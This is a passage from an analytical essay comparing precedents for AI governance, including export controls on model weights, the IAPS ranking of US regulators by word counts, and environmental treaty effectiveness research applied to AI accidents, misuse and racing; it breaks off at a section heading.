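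Governments have still tried to control weights. *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, from the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, describes a January 2025 rule that added an export control on the unpublished weights of certain advanced models. According to Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls*, this would have been the first export control on weights. In May 2025, just before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule. It said the rule would have stifled American innovation and damaged diplomatic relations. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) reports that a new rule in November 2026 formally rescinded the 2025 rule and tightened controls on chips for overseas data centres.

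The objection about innovation resembles arguments from the encryption dispute. But the 2025 rule also covered chips worldwide, so its withdrawal wasn't a judgment on controlling weights alone. The government also never enforced the rule, so nobody knows whether its controls on weights would have worked.

China, which proposed export controls on some advanced models in October 2026, may provide a better test. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) reports that the draft doesn't cover access to certain AI services through websites and apps, so foreigners could keep using a model whose weights they couldn't freely obtain. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) notes that a model isn't a physical item, which makes it harder to say what counts as exporting one.

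A precedent can serve as a warning in two ways. Encryption is a warning because its controls failed and openly released models resemble it. Hatz describes the opposite case, in which a policy succeeded for nuclear technology but would probably fail for AI because the two differ. To know which kind of lesson to draw, an official needs both the precedent's distance from AI and whether its governance worked. Vermeer discusses outcomes only in his text.

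### Why genetic engineering is only a partial answer

For accessible and dangerous AI, Vermeer prefers genetic engineering, a less similar precedent with a better record. In his table, it differs from openly released models on two of the four characteristics, the same number as nuclear technology. Its advantage is its early history, when researchers voluntarily paused certain experiments before agreeing on the Asilomar precautions.

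The count gives the two mismatches equal weight, but one is serious. Genetic engineering requires physical material, while downloaded models can be copied without any. Vermeer argues that effective governance usually concentrates on physical assets, so AI lacks something that may have helped the governance of genetic engineering succeed. The other mismatch, the low barriers in genetic engineering, is less worrying because a regime that can cope with many small laboratories might find a few large frontier AI companies easier to deal with.

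Changing genetic engineering's dual-use score to "yes" makes it look more like AI, but it also changes which history belongs in the row. The usual reason for a "yes" is that people can use the same techniques to make biological weapons. If the row includes those weapons, its record should include the secret Soviet weapons programme as well as Asilomar. An official can't fairly use the wider definition to show that genetic engineering resembles AI, then judge its governance by Asilomar's good outcome alone.

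Asilomar's success also depended on conditions that may not hold for AI. The researchers were a fairly small community, broadly agreed that the risks were real, and kept to technical questions of safety. Vermeer says there is no similar consensus about AI, and notes that even many signatories of the 2023 letter ignored its proposed pause. He expects a pause to fail without such a consensus, though he thinks a serious incident could change that. He therefore mostly advises building trusted institutions and shared norms. This is sensible, but it leaves open what a government should do about a dangerous model that is already public.

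### What yes-or-no answers lose and gain

A "yes" can cover very different amounts of risk. Nuclear technology and encryption both get a "yes" on risk, although Vermeer thinks the security risks of encryption are probably smaller than those people discuss for AI. For the internet's barriers to development, he wrote "decreasing over time" instead of yes or no.

The yes-or-no format also suits some technologies better than others. Horowitz and Kahn (2025), in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, argue that a state either has nuclear weapons or doesn't, and that even an old, crude weapon has enormous political consequences. They say the strategic value of AI is continuous. Asking whether a state has powerful AI therefore requires choosing a threshold, which isn't necessary when asking whether it has nuclear weapons. Graded scores and weights could record more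 of these differences, but anyone using them would have to defend many more judgments.

The yes-or-no entries make Vermeer's table easy to check. A reader who thinks genetic engineering is dual use can change one word and immediately see how that affects the comparison. With a five-point scale, two readers might disagree about what a 2 meant before they could argue about whether it was right.

Yes-or-no answers also suit conditional conclusions. A government considering the nuclear model first needs to know whether AI depends on physical assets that the government can control. Vermeer says the model would be less applicable if no such assets exist, and AI could lack them even if it matched nuclear technology on the other three characteristics.

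## IAPS, 2024: ranking US regulators by measured variables

Vermeer took most of his precedents from proposals already in circulation and filled in the answers himself. Anderson-Samways, Delaney and colleagues (2024) tried to find precedents by measurement instead. In *AI-relevant regulatory precedents*, written for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, they scored US federal agencies on features that seemed relevant to an AI regulator. They call it the first systematic search for case studies on regulating advanced AI.

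The rows of their matrix are agencies, such as the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), and most of the columns describe how an agency regulates, whereas Allen and Chan's dimensions, like most of Vermeer's, described the technology. AI has no row, so a high score means only that an agency has a lot of something the authors think an AI regulator may need, not that the agency's problem resembles AI. They borrow this approach from the political scientist John Gerring, who recommends studying "extreme" cases, meaning those with unusual values on the feature of interest. They count the top 5% as extreme and admit that the cut-off is arbitrary.

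They also say a high score is a reason to study an agency, not an endorsement of how it regulates. They defend their data only as a basis for choosing which cases to study.

### The six variables

The variables came from case studies that think tanks had already written with AI in mind. The case studies covered the FDA, the federal programme that controls dangerous pathogens, the boards that review research on human subjects, early eco-labels, and safety in aviation and nuclear power.

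| Variable | What the authors counted |
|---|---|
| Intensity | Words such as "shall" and "must" in the Code of Federal Regulations, the official collection of US regulations |
| Expertise | Share of staff with a doctorate |
| Enforcement | Fines since 2000 on companies now in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms |
| Risk assessment | 23 terms and their variants, such as "risk-based" and "safety analysis" |
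| Uncertainty | 24 terms and their variants, such as "Monte Carlo" and "fault tree" |
| Tail risk (unlikely but very severe harm) | 20 terms and their variants, such as "black swan" and "catastrophic risk" |

Enforcement combines three figures drawn from each agency's 1,000 largest fines: the total value of the fines on S&P 500 companies, the number above $30 million, and the number above 0.1% of the company's market value. The last figure captures fines that are large relative to the company's size.

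For the three word counts, the authors collected terms from the literature and a thesaurus, asked experts to check them, and then looked for false matches. "Rate risk", for example, repeatedly matched "interest rate risk".

The tail-risk count failed. Two experts marked whether each term captured the idea of tail risk, and they agreed on only 46% of the terms, which is no better than chance. The search results were also poor. The Federal Crop Insurance Corporation had 136 matches, many of them in rules for a policy called catastrophic risk protection, and no other agency had more than eight. All three of the EPA's matches came from a regulation on its employees' personal property claims.

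Given these results, Anderson-Samways and colleagues were clearly right to drop the variable, which they did because the feature was hard to count, not because anyone thought it unimportant. But the final ranking now omits a feature that an AI regulator would badly need, since unlikely catastrophes are one of the main reasons people want to regulate advanced AI.

### Results for six agencies

The table gives each regulator's percentile rank on each variable, then its overall result on two scales. The Federal Reserve (the Fed) supervises banks, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses nuclear power plants. A dash means the authors had no data. They report overall min-max scores only for the EPA and the Fed; the other four are calculated from their published counts by the same method.

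| Agency | Intensity | Expertise | Enforcement | Risk assessment | Uncertainty | Overall percentile | Overall min-max |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPA | 100 | 96 | 98 | 99 | 100 | 100 | 1 |
| Fed | 93 | 99 | 86 | 100 | 97 | 100 | 0.54 |
| SEC | 96 | 73 | 100 | 97 | 100 | 99 | 0.50 |
| NRC | 97 | 88 | 48 | 98 | 98 | 98 | 0.24 |
| FDA | 98 | – | 90 | 95 | 0 | 97 | 0.18 |
| Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | 98 | – | 78 | 94 | 98 | 96 | 0.16 |

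The EPA is the only agency in the top 5% on all five variables. The Fed has the most risk-assessment terms (1,165), largely because of its rules on how much capital banks must hold. The SEC leads on enforcement, with 118 fines above $30 million, though only 3% of its staff have doctorates. The NRC has issued one fine of that size.

### Percentiles and min-max scores

A percentile rank shows an agency's place in the order but not the size of the gaps. The EPA and the Fed both round to 100 overall, so they look equal. Min-max scaling keeps the gaps:

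min-max score = (agency's value − lowest value) / (highest value − lowest value)

Min-max scaling gives the highest agency a score of 1 and the lowest a score of 0. The EPA scores nearly twice as high as the Fed, but the Fed's 0.54 is far above the average of 0.03. One very high value pushes almost all the other agencies' scores towards zero. For example, the Fed's 400,042 restriction words put it in the 93rd percentile for intensity, but its min-max score is only about 0.08 because the EPA has 4.8 million.

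The choice of scale can also change the order. Anderson-Samways and colleagues average the min-max scores, counting each variable equally, and then convert the result to a percentile. If they had averaged percentiles instead, the FAA would have risen from last of these six to fourth, and the FDA would have fallen to last. The FDA has no uncertainty terms and the FAA has 14, which puts them at percentiles 0 and 98. Their min-max scores are much closer, at 0 and 0.15, because the highest count, the EPA's, is 94.

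With min-max scores, removing one agency can also change the order of the others. Without the EPA, the SEC would have the most uncertainty terms, so its score on that variable would rise from 0.35 to 1 and it would overtake the Fed overall.

Percentiles are good enough for a reading list, since a researcher who will study five agencies mostly needs to know which are near the top. Min-max scores are better for judging whether one agency stands out, though scoring twice as high as another agency doesn't make the EPA twice as relevant to AI.

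Both scales are also biased towards agencies with long rulebooks, because they use word counts that aren't adjusted for length. The EPA has about 19 uncertainty terms per million restriction words, and the SEC has about 57. The Fed and the NRC also score higher than the EPA on this rough measure. An agency with a short but demanding rulebook would score poorly in the original ranking.

### Do the raters agree?

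The validity of the word counts depends on whether the chosen terms capture the intended idea. To test this, IAPS asked experts to mark each main term Y or N. Two experts rated each list, except the risk assessment list, which three experts rated.

| Variable | Raw agreement | Krippendorff's alpha | Gwet's AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 88% | −0.05 | 0.86 |
| Uncertainty | 67% | 0.29 | 0.38 |
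| Tail risk | 46% | −0.12 | −0.02 |

Both statistics correct for the agreement that raters would reach by luck:

coefficient = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. The two statistics estimate chance agreement differently, which matters a lot when almost every answer is the same.

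Suppose two raters each mark 20 terms, giving 19 Ys and one N. They put the N on different terms, so they agree on 18 of the 20, or 90%. Alpha estimates chance agreement as the probability that two marks drawn at random from the pool of 40 match. That is about 90.3%, so alpha is slightly below zero. AC1 estimates chance agreement as 2π(1 − π), where π is the share of Ys. Here π is 0.95, so chance agreement is 9.5% and AC1 is about 0.89. The same marks therefore make the terms look useless by alpha and excellent by AC1.

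Because the experts accepted nearly every risk-assessment term, IAPS reports both alpha and AC1. It turned to AC1 only after alpha came out low, but it followed a published rule for choosing between such statistics, added the third expert first, and printed the low alpha next to the higher AC1. These steps are reasons not to suspect, as one normally might, that it chose AC1 for the better result. With raw agreement at 88%, AC1 is surely the fairer summary.

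The measure of uncertainty terms is less reliable. The 95% confidence interval for its alpha runs from −0.05 to 0.62, which includes zero, the value for no agreement beyond chance. The variable still has the same weight as the others in the overall score, and it accounts for much of the EPA's lead. Without it, the Fed's score would be about 71% of the EPA's instead of 54%.

Agreement between raters shows only that experts associate a phrase such as "risk-based" with risk assessment, not that an agency whose rules often use the phrase is good at assessing risks.

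### Five expert interviews

To check the results against experience, the authors interviewed five people who had spent decades working in or on US regulation. They asked each interviewee to name agencies that stood out on each variable, then looked up where those agencies ranked.

The EPA did very well. Interviewees named it for all six variables, including tail risk, and all five of them named it for risk assessment. One called it "just the best at risk regulation, period." Interviewees named the FDA for five variables.

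The match was poor on enforcement. Three interviewees named the Department of Transportation, which was in the 36th percentile, and one named the Department of Agriculture, which was in the 4th. Another named the Occupational Safety and Health Administration as possibly strong, while a colleague called it bad at enforcement. IAPS advises some scepticism about this variable.

The interviewees' lists give little support to the financial regulators' high scores. Interviewees named no individual financial regulator for more than one variable, although several rank near the top. Anderson-Samways and colleagues suggest that this may just reflect the small number of interviews. Another possibility is that bank capital rules are full of phrases such as "risk-weighted", which the search would count even when they only name a step in a formula.

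The interviews couldn't settle this because the interviewers asked only which agencies stood out. Interviewees could name a strong agency that the counts had missed, but nobody asked them whether a high-scoring agency deserved its place.

### The FDA's zero, hemp and train horns

The FDA scores zero on uncertainty, although it approves or rejects drugs based on clinical trials, whose results are inherently uncertain. Two interviewees named it as especially good at dealing with uncertainty. The score is probably zero because the FDA discusses statistical methods in guidance documents and reviews of individual drugs, which aren't in the Code of Federal Regulations. The authors acknowledge that the Code is a weak guide to what agencies do day to day, a problem three of their interviewees raised.

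Other measures suit the FDA badly. It usually makes companies stop selling a dangerous product instead of fining them, so the enforcement data miss much of what it does. Its expertise score is missing because the personnel data cover only its parent, the Department of Health and Human Services. If the FDA had the parent's share of doctorates, about 21%, its overall min-max score would rise from 0.18 to about 0.30, ahead of the NRC. But the parent also includes the National Institutes of Health, which employs many scientists, so 21% may well be too high for the FDA.

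The NRC's fines are similarly hard to interpret. A nuclear plant can't run without a licence, so the commission can threaten to revoke it, which is much worse than a fine. A small total in fines could mean that enforcement is weak or that operators comply because they fear losing their licences.

IAPS also ranked individual regulations, using the three variables available at that level. Rules on growing hemp and on sounding train horns at road crossings both reached the top 0.1%. IAPS calls these results "amusingly irrelevant", but they show how the counts go wrong. The hemp rule has ten uncertainty terms, probably because laboratories must report the margin of error when they test the plants for THC, cannabis's intoxicating compound. The train-horn rule has 182 risk terms. The search list includes "significant risk threshold", which is part of the rule's test for where trains may stay silent.

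The problem in the hemp example also affects the EPA. Almost a third of the EPA's uncertainty terms come from one regulation on monitoring air quality, where much of the uncertainty is presumably about instrument precision. The uncertainty in regulating AI is mostly about what harms will occur and how likely they are, so an agency can be very good at handling measurement uncertainty without having much to teach AI regulators.

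### What measurement changes

Using measured variables removes some judgements from the comparison. Nobody had to decide whether the EPA's rules are "high" or "moderate" in intensity, and anyone with the same data can repeat the count. The data and term lists are public, so critics can find an error such as the FDA's zero and see what caused it more easily than they could with a shaded cell.

The search also turned up agencies that few people in the AI debate had considered. The Office of Commercial Space Transportation, part of the FAA, ranks in the 98th percentile overall, though data were available for only three variables. It licenses private rocket launches and requires operators to analyse flight safety, which makes it at least as interesting a precedent for AI as some of the usual candidates.

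The ranking still relies on judgement, mostly in the choice of variables. Anderson-Samways and colleagues criticise earlier researchers for choosing case studies by intuition, but they take their own variables from those same case studies. If intuition led researchers to the FDA and nuclear safety, the variables drawn from those cases will reflect that intuition too. Different cases might have suggested variables that are not among the six, such as independence from industry, speed of rule-making or the power to stop a product before launch.

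None of the variables measures whether regulation worked. The authors cite a doctoral thesis in which heavily regulated facilities did more to prevent pollution than lightly regulated ones. This is some evidence for including regulatory intensity, but it comes from environmental regulation, which is the field of the agency that ranked first. The authors also warn against pursuing intensity for its own sake.

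Looking for high scores on intensity also rules out the light-touch approach to the early internet, which Cruz wants for AI. That approach produced few restrictions and had no dedicated regulator, so the search would miss it however successful it was. This is fine for researchers who have already decided to study strong regulators, but the ranking can't help anyone decide whether AI needs one, which is one of the main questions in AI policy.

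### Two comparisons with cases picked by hand

Susan Dudley, whom the IAPS authors thank for her input, did include the internet. Her essay, the subject of GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Lessons from the Past for Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2024), compares the internet with commercial flight and biotechnology. She asks whether AI's risks are so new that they require an entirely new regulatory framework, or whether existing principles and powers can deal with some of them. Governments regulated her three cases to different degrees, so the comparison at least allows for the conclusion that existing principles and powers can deal with some of AI's risks. She calls her lessons preliminary, and with only three cases, replacing one could easily change them.

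In *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, Behrens and Özcan picked civil nuclear power, food, pharmaceuticals and aviation. They based the choice on two features of advanced AI: it could cause large, irreversible harm that is hard to predict, and that harm could cross borders. They also required each industry to have a well-developed system for assessing risk. The industries match AI only loosely in places, since they say cross-border harm applies especially to nuclear power and aviation.

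In all four industries, IAPS found that governments define acceptable risk, companies must prove they meet the standard, and inspectors keep checking after a product is on sale or a plant is running. At the time, AI companies mostly set their own limits, and no outside body had to check them.

This is a useful description of mature regulation, but Behrens and Özcan looked only at industries with well-developed systems, so they can't tell whether the common features made those industries safe. Badly regulated industries might have had the same features on paper. They mention the light regulation of banks before the 2008 crisis and the Boeing crashes of 2018 and 2019 as warnings, but they don't include the banks in the comparison, and the Boeing case comes from one of their four successful industries.

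Reading about a few regulators closely catches things that a word count misses. Behrens and Özcan report that the NRC requires operators to keep the risk of core damage below 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year, and the risk of a large radioactive release below 1 in a million. Both are limits on tail risk, yet the IAPS search found no tail-risk terms in the NRC's regulations. Behrens and Özcan also stress that how much risk to accept is largely a judgement call, even when a regulator states it as a number.

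The US regulators of all four of their industries also did well in the IAPS ranking: the NRC for nuclear power, the FDA for medicines and most food, and the FAA for aviation. The search by measured variables therefore mainly added agencies to the familiar list, most prominently the EPA and the bank regulators, and gave little evidence that people had been studying the wrong agencies.

The two think tanks drew very different conclusions from their comparisons. IAPS searched the whole Code of Federal Regulations and recommended only further reading. *AI risk thresholds policy recommendations for the AI Action Summit*, from the Centre for Future Generations, which also published Behrens and Özcan's study, urges countries to agree on international risk thresholds for AI and to create national regulators to apply international safety standards. It cites common practice in the four industries as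 support. That may be good advice, but the example of four well-regulated industries isn't enough evidence that the practice works and would work for AI.

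## Environmental treaties: dimensions drawn from research on what makes regimes work

Neither the RAND table nor the IAPS ranking includes a test of whether its columns are related to successful governance. Political scientists have run such tests on environmental treaties. *Environmental Regime Effectiveness* (Miles, Underdal and colleagues, 2002) compares 14 international regimes on dimensions taken from a theory of why some problems are harder to solve than others, then checks those dimensions against what the regimes achieved. Twelve of the regimes deal with environmental issues, including whaling, oil pollution from ships and damage to the ozone layer. The other two cover satellite telecommunications and nuclear non-proliferation.

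To turn these histories into data, researchers wrote a case study of each regime, divided the regime into components or into phases before and after a major change, and scored each piece (Breitmeier, Underdal and Young, *The Effectiveness of International Environmental Regimes*, 2011). The result is a precedent matrix with 33 variables and 44 cases, 37 of them usable for studying effectiveness. Unlike RAND's and IAPS's matrices, it has columns for outcomes.

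### Malignity, knowledge and capacity

In Underdal's theory, a problem can be hard because people don't understand it well enough to know what would help, or because their interests conflict so much that they can't agree on a remedy or keep to one. He calls the conflict of interests political malignity, and calls a problem with little of it benign. Malignity has three parts.

Incongruity is a gap between what is best for each party and what is best for all of them together. A fishing fleet keeps all of any extra catch but shares the harm from a depleted stock with every other fleet, so all the fleets take too much. Satellite operators have a more benign problem, because none of them wants to transmit on a frequency that a neighbour is using. Once they agree who uses which frequency, they have little reason to cheat.

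Asymmetry means the parties are in different positions and so want different things. French potash mines once put large amounts of salt into the Rhine. This harmed the Dutch, who live downstream, but France had little to gain from stopping.

Cumulative cleavages exist when the same parties oppose each other on issue after issue. If the sides change from issue to issue, a government that loses on one can win on another, which leaves room for a deal.

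Coders scored each problem's malignity from 1 (mostly benign) to 4 (strongly malign), based on how the parties themselves saw it. An AI race between two governments would therefore score as fairly benign if both regarded it as ordinary commercial competition, however dangerous it was.

The theory also includes problem-solving capacity, which has three components: the institutional setting, such as voting rules; the distribution of power between "pushers", who want action, and "laggards", who resist it; and the skill and energy of the people leading the negotiations. Capacity is partly a feature of the regime. Scoring it separately lets researchers ask whether good institutions can make up for a difficult problem.

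### What the cases show

Underdal put the odds of a significant improvement in behaviour at 19 to 1 (a probability of about 95%) when a high-capacity system deals with a fairly well understood problem that isn't malign. The odds fell to 1 to 8 (about 11%) for a low-capacity system facing a malign and poorly understood problem.

The odds can't be simple counts, because a ratio of 19 successes to one failure requires at least 20 cases, and Breitmeier and colleagues had only 12 non-malign cases when they reanalysed the data. The figures presumably come from a statistical model. The difference between easy and hard problems may well be large, but 37 cases are too few to estimate either probability precisely.

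Malignity by itself mattered less than the team had expected. It did the most damage when combined with uncertainty, and a solid knowledge base reduced its effect. A matrix that adds up its columns misses this interaction, because adding assumes that each dimension acts independently. If malignity and uncertainty make each other worse, two problems with the same total can have very different prospects.

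To see whether the results held elsewhere, Breitmeier and colleagues compared them with the International Regimes Database, a separate project covering 23 regimes. The table gives average partial correlations from both. A partial correlation runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two variables are related after controlling for a third.

| | Miles: change in behaviour | Miles: problem solving | Database: compliance | Database: change in the problem |
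|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty | −0.36 | −0.31 | −0.30 | −0.20 |
| Malignity | −0.11 | −0.12 | −0.27 | −0.31 |
| Power favours pushers | 0.40 | 0.21 | −0.17 | −0.15 |
| Majority voting | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.10 |

The findings on uncertainty are the most consistent. Malignity appears harmful in the database, but its link with compliance almost disappeared when Breitmeier and colleagues included several variables in one model.

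Power is the strangest row, since it helps in one dataset and appears to hurt in the other. One reason is that powerful pushers matter mainly when interests conflict. In the database, their power correlated with compliance at 0.53 where interests were least compatible and at −0.14 where the parties largely agreed. This is plausible, because parties need little pushing towards something they already want. But malignity can also reasonably be measured by the parties' incentives to break the rules instead of by the incompatibility of their interests, and when the researchers did this, the pattern reversed.

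Some of the disagreement also comes from the coders. For regimes that appear in both datasets, the two teams' scores did not differ systematically on malignity, but they did on power. The database's coders rated pushers as stronger in about 70% of the cases where the power scores differed.

The theory's core variables are weak predictors of whether a regime changed the problem. Predictions based on them were correct in 63% of the cases in the database, compared with about half by chance. A model that also included how demanding and binding the rules were, and how far states complied, reached 81%. Both models were tested on the cases used to build them, so they would probably do worse on new ones. The core model, with one regime feature added, accounted fairly well for regimes that became more effective over time, but it missed every decline, so officials could not rely on it for warning of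 one.

The samples are also smaller than they look. The database divides its regimes into 92 elements. Two experts scored 80 of them and one expert scored the other 12, and the analyses count each expert's scoring of an element as a separate case, for a total of 172. Two scorings of the same element aren't independent, so the tests probably overstate statistical significance.

Both projects study only problems for which states made a binding agreement. They leave out problems so malign that no agreement emerged, which could make malignity look less harmful than it is. There may also be a bias in the other direction, because the coders worked from case studies of how each regime had turned out. Someone who knows that a regime succeeded may rate its problem as easier, which would make malignity look more harmful.

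### A score for effectiveness

Miles and colleagues measured success in two ways. They asked how much behaviour had changed compared with what would have happened without the regime, and how close the result came to the collective optimum, where no party can gain more without another losing. Helm and Sprinz, in *Measuring Regime Effectiveness*, combined the two comparisons in one number, often called the Oslo-Potsdam score:

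effectiveness = (actual − no-regime) / (optimum − no-regime)

Suppose a group of countries would emit 100 units of pollution without a regime, emits 60 with one, and would emit 20 at the optimum. The score is (60 − 100) / (20 − 100) = 0.5, so the regime has achieved half of the possible improvement. Helm and Sprinz applied the score to two European air-pollution treaties and found that both had helped but fell well short of the optimum.

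The actual figure is usually the easiest of the three to measure. The other two are estimates, and changing either one can change the score a lot:

| No-regime | Actual | Optimum | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60 | 20 | 0.50 |
| 70 | 60 | 20 | 0.20 |
| 140 | 60 | 20 | 0.67 |
| 100 | 60 | 40 | 0.67 |
| 100 | 60 | 0 | 0.40 |

The no-regime figure is particularly hard to know because nobody observes it. Hovi, Sprinz and Underdal list five ways to estimate it in *The Oslo-Potsdam Solution to Measuring Regime Effectiveness*. Researchers can ask experts, simulate what governments would have decided, or calculate what each country would do if it weighed only its own costs and damages. They can also start from conditions before the regime, or try to separate its effect statistically.

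Using earlier conditions as the baseline ignores whatever was already changing, although the figures are available. For example, the United States banned most aerosol sprays containing chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the main chemicals that destroy ozone, in 1978. The Montreal Protocol, the treaty that limits these chemicals, came nine years later, so some of the later fall in CFC use might have happened without it.

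Helm and Sprinz treat the no-regime outcome as a Nash equilibrium, where no state can do better by changing its own policy while the others keep theirs. The political scientist Oran Young objected that a situation can have several such equilibria, so their theory may not give a single figure. Hovi and colleagues accept this but reply that imprecise estimates can still show whether effectiveness rose or fell, if the errors are about the same each time.

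That defence is reasonable when comparing one regime before and after a change in its rules. It is much weaker for a precedent matrix, because the errors in guessing how many states would have nuclear weapons without a treaty have little in common with the errors in guessing how many aircraft would have crashed. Young (2003) also maintained in *Determining Regime Effectiveness* that the problems with both the no-regime figure and the optimum remained.

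Young also complained that the score covers too little. When companies gave up CFCs, many turned to hydrofluorocarbons, which don't harm the ozone layer but do warm the climate. A score for ozone alone would leave out this side effect and the considerable warming avoided by giving up CFCs. Grundig (2012), in *Dealing with the temporal domain of regime effectiveness*, adds that the score doesn't deal adequately with time. A treaty that takes ten years to work may score close to zero after two years.

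### Two problems in the atmosphere

Ozone depletion and climate change look similar because in both, gases released anywhere can do damage everywhere, and the damage lasts for decades. Miles and colleagues included the ozone regime but not the climate regime, which appears in the later database. The ratings below are illustrative and aren't taken from either project.

| Dimension | Ozone, late 1980s | Climate, today |
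|---|---|---|
| Incongruity | Fairly low: the United States expected to gain from cutting CFCs even if it acted alone | High: a state pays for its own cuts and gets a small share of the benefit |
| Asymmetry | Moderate: rich countries used most CFCs, and poorer ones wanted to use more | High: oil exporters lose from cuts, while low-lying islands may become uninhabitable without them |
| Cumulative cleavages | Moderate: rich and poor countries disagreed, mainly about who would pay | High: rich and poor countries divide over targets, money and past responsibility |
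| State of knowledge | Moderate: scientists still disputed what caused the Antarctic ozone hole when states signed in 1987 | Good on the human cause, weaker on local damage |
| Capacity | High: a two-thirds majority can tighten existing limits, and the United States was a pusher | Low: states decide by consensus, and large emitters have often been laggards |

CFC production has almost ended, while greenhouse-gas emissions have grown. *Regime Effectiveness* (2015) calls the climate regime's effectiveness "exceedingly low" and attributes this mainly to the problem being very malign, and partly to the regime's design. That judgement predates the Paris Agreement and concerns targets that excluded developing countries' growing emissions.

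The knowledge row doesn't fit this account. Governments know more about the cause of climate change today than they knew about the cause of the ozone hole in 1987, and knowledge was the most consistent factor in success in both datasets. Breitmeier and colleagues note that it isn't sufficient. A precedent matrix with a column for scientific uncertainty but none for malignity would make climate look like the easier problem.

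A matrix limited to the six dimensions common in tables like those of RAND and Allen and Chan could also miss the difference. Diffusion and harm type would capture some of it, but none of the six records whether a state gains by acting alone. That is arguably the most important contrast between the two problems, and it is the first thing to ask about any proposed AI treaty.

### Mitchell's objection

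It would be premature to copy the Montreal Protocol's voting rule or its trade restrictions for AI on the basis of these results. Mitchell (2006) explains in *Problem Structure, Institutional Design, and the Relative Effectiveness of International Environmental Agreements* that a treaty may succeed because its designers did well or because the problem was easy. Comparing treaties can't show which unless the comparison first accounts for problem structure, the features of a problem that make cooperation easy or hard.

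Allowing for problem structure is difficult because it also shapes a treaty's design. Mitchell compares the Montreal Protocol with the Convention on International Trade in Endangered Species (CITES). A limited number of factories made ozone-depleting chemicals, while millions of people could smuggle animals or plants. The small number of factories made the Montreal Protocol easier to enforce, and it also influenced which kinds of monitoring and enforcement states wrote into the treaty. Researchers can therefore credit a treaty's design for success that came from an easier problem.

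Mitchell thinks problem structure limits negotiators' choice of treaty design but leaves them real alternatives, so institutions can have an effect of their own. He proposes comparing treaties on very similar problems to see which designs negotiators chose and how they worked. His example is tuna fishing on the high seas. Eight multilateral agreements cover it, though two never entered into force. The agreements deal with similar fish, fleets and markets, but they use different rules, such as quotas, closed seasons and minimum sizes.

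Mitchell's method of comparing similar agreements is almost the opposite of how people build precedent matrices for AI. Vermeer, for example, deliberately picked technologies that differ. Variety is useful for finding ideas, but it makes identifying which part of a regime produced its results very hard. Mitchell's method has a limitation too. If every tuna agreement has a scientific committee, comparing them can't show whether scientific committees help. AI also has no set of eight similar treaties to compare.

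Mitchell also objects to a single malignity score because two equally malign problems can need different remedies. In what he calls a collaboration problem, such as overfishing, everyone is tempted to cheat, so he expects careful monitoring and sanctions. In an upstream/downstream problem, one side does the harm and the other suffers it, so he expects rewards. The Netherlands, for example, agreed to pay part of the cost of reducing the salt that French mines put into the Rhine. When a state lacks the money or skill to comply, other states are more likely to offer help than to threaten it. An official who had only a malignity score of 3 would expect trouble without knowing which of these remedies to try.

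Finally, problem structure affects what counts as success. A ban on whaling works if catches fall and stay low. A fisheries agreement usually needs catches to fall first and then rise to a sustainable level above what an overfished stock could supply. If a matrix measured success as "less of the activity", that rise would count as a failure. AI governance is more like the fisheries case wherever governments want people to use AI more, but safely.

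### Splitting AI into three problems

Miles and colleagues divided 14 regimes into 44 parts before comparing them. Olav Schram Stokke took this idea further in a 2012 book about disaggregating regimes, which Spilker reviewed in *Does Disaggregation Facilitate Our Understanding of International Regimes?* AI needs similar treatment because people use the word "AI" for problems with different structures.

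Accidents are harms that neither the developer nor the user intended. Misuse is the deliberate use of AI to cause harm. In competitive racing, companies or governments take fewer precautions because they fear falling behind. The ratings below are again illustrative, with reasons that readers can dispute.

| Dimension | Accidents | Misuse | Competitive racing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incongruity | Moderate: developers lose customers when a product fails, but other people bear most of the cost of a disaster | Moderate: most governments want to stop criminals, but developers bear little of the harm | High: each competitor may gain by speeding up, whatever the others do |
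| Asymmetry | Low: any country that uses AI can have accidents | High: a model built in one country can help criminals attack people in another | Moderate: leaders want to keep their lead, and followers want to close it |
| Cumulative cleavages | Low: rivals can share many safety lessons at little cost | Moderate: governments disagree about whether some uses, such as surveillance, are misuse | High: the main rivals also compete over trade and defence |
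| State of knowledge | Good for common faults, poor for rare disasters | Good for fraud, poor for AI-assisted weapons | Poor: competitors can't be sure how far ahead anyone is or what a lead is worth |

On the four-point malignity scale, accidents might get a 2, misuse a 3 and racing a 4. A single row for "AI" would average these to 3, which is wrong for accidents and racing. An official who used that row to find the closest precedent would get only one, though each of the three problems may have a different one.

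Mitchell's categories also suggest different institutions for different AI problems. Accidents call largely for common standards, shared reports of what went wrong, and help for regulators who lack expertise. Misuse is partly an upstream/downstream problem, so countries where developers are based may want something in return for restricting what those developers release. Racing is a collaboration problem, so an agreement to slow down would need monitoring and probably penalties.

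The environmental evidence supports these suggestions only indirectly, because both datasets cover agreements between states, while companies lead in AI. Breitmeier and colleagues point out that theories built on collective action work fairly well for the environment and trade but seem much less useful for human rights. AI racing between governments may have more in common with arms control, for which researchers have a separate body of cases.

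The three AI problems also affect one another. A company that is racing has less time to test its models, which makes accidents more likely. Racing could therefore cause an accident treaty to fail, even though accidents on their own are a fairly benign problem. Misuse may need to be divided further, since fraud is common and well understood, while an AI-assisted biological attack would be rare and hard to predict. Each division makes the ratings more accurate but leaves fewer past cases similar enough to learn from.

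## Do such ratings predict outcomes? Arms control records and forecasting experiments

Validating a precedent matrix means showing that its ratings predict outcomes in cases its author didn't use to choose the dimensions or settle the scores. A good fit to the original cases is much weaker evidence, because an author who knows how they ended can unintentionally pick dimensions that sort them. The research on environmental regimes came closer to validation than the RAND or IAPS comparisons did, but it covers few problems that resemble an AI race between governments. Arms control is more similar to such a race, and political scientists have rated a large set of weapons on two dimensions and compared the ratings with the treaties that followed. Forecasting researchers have tested another assumption behind these matrices, that rating how similar past cases are to a new one helps people predict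 how the new one will end.

### Distinguishability and integration

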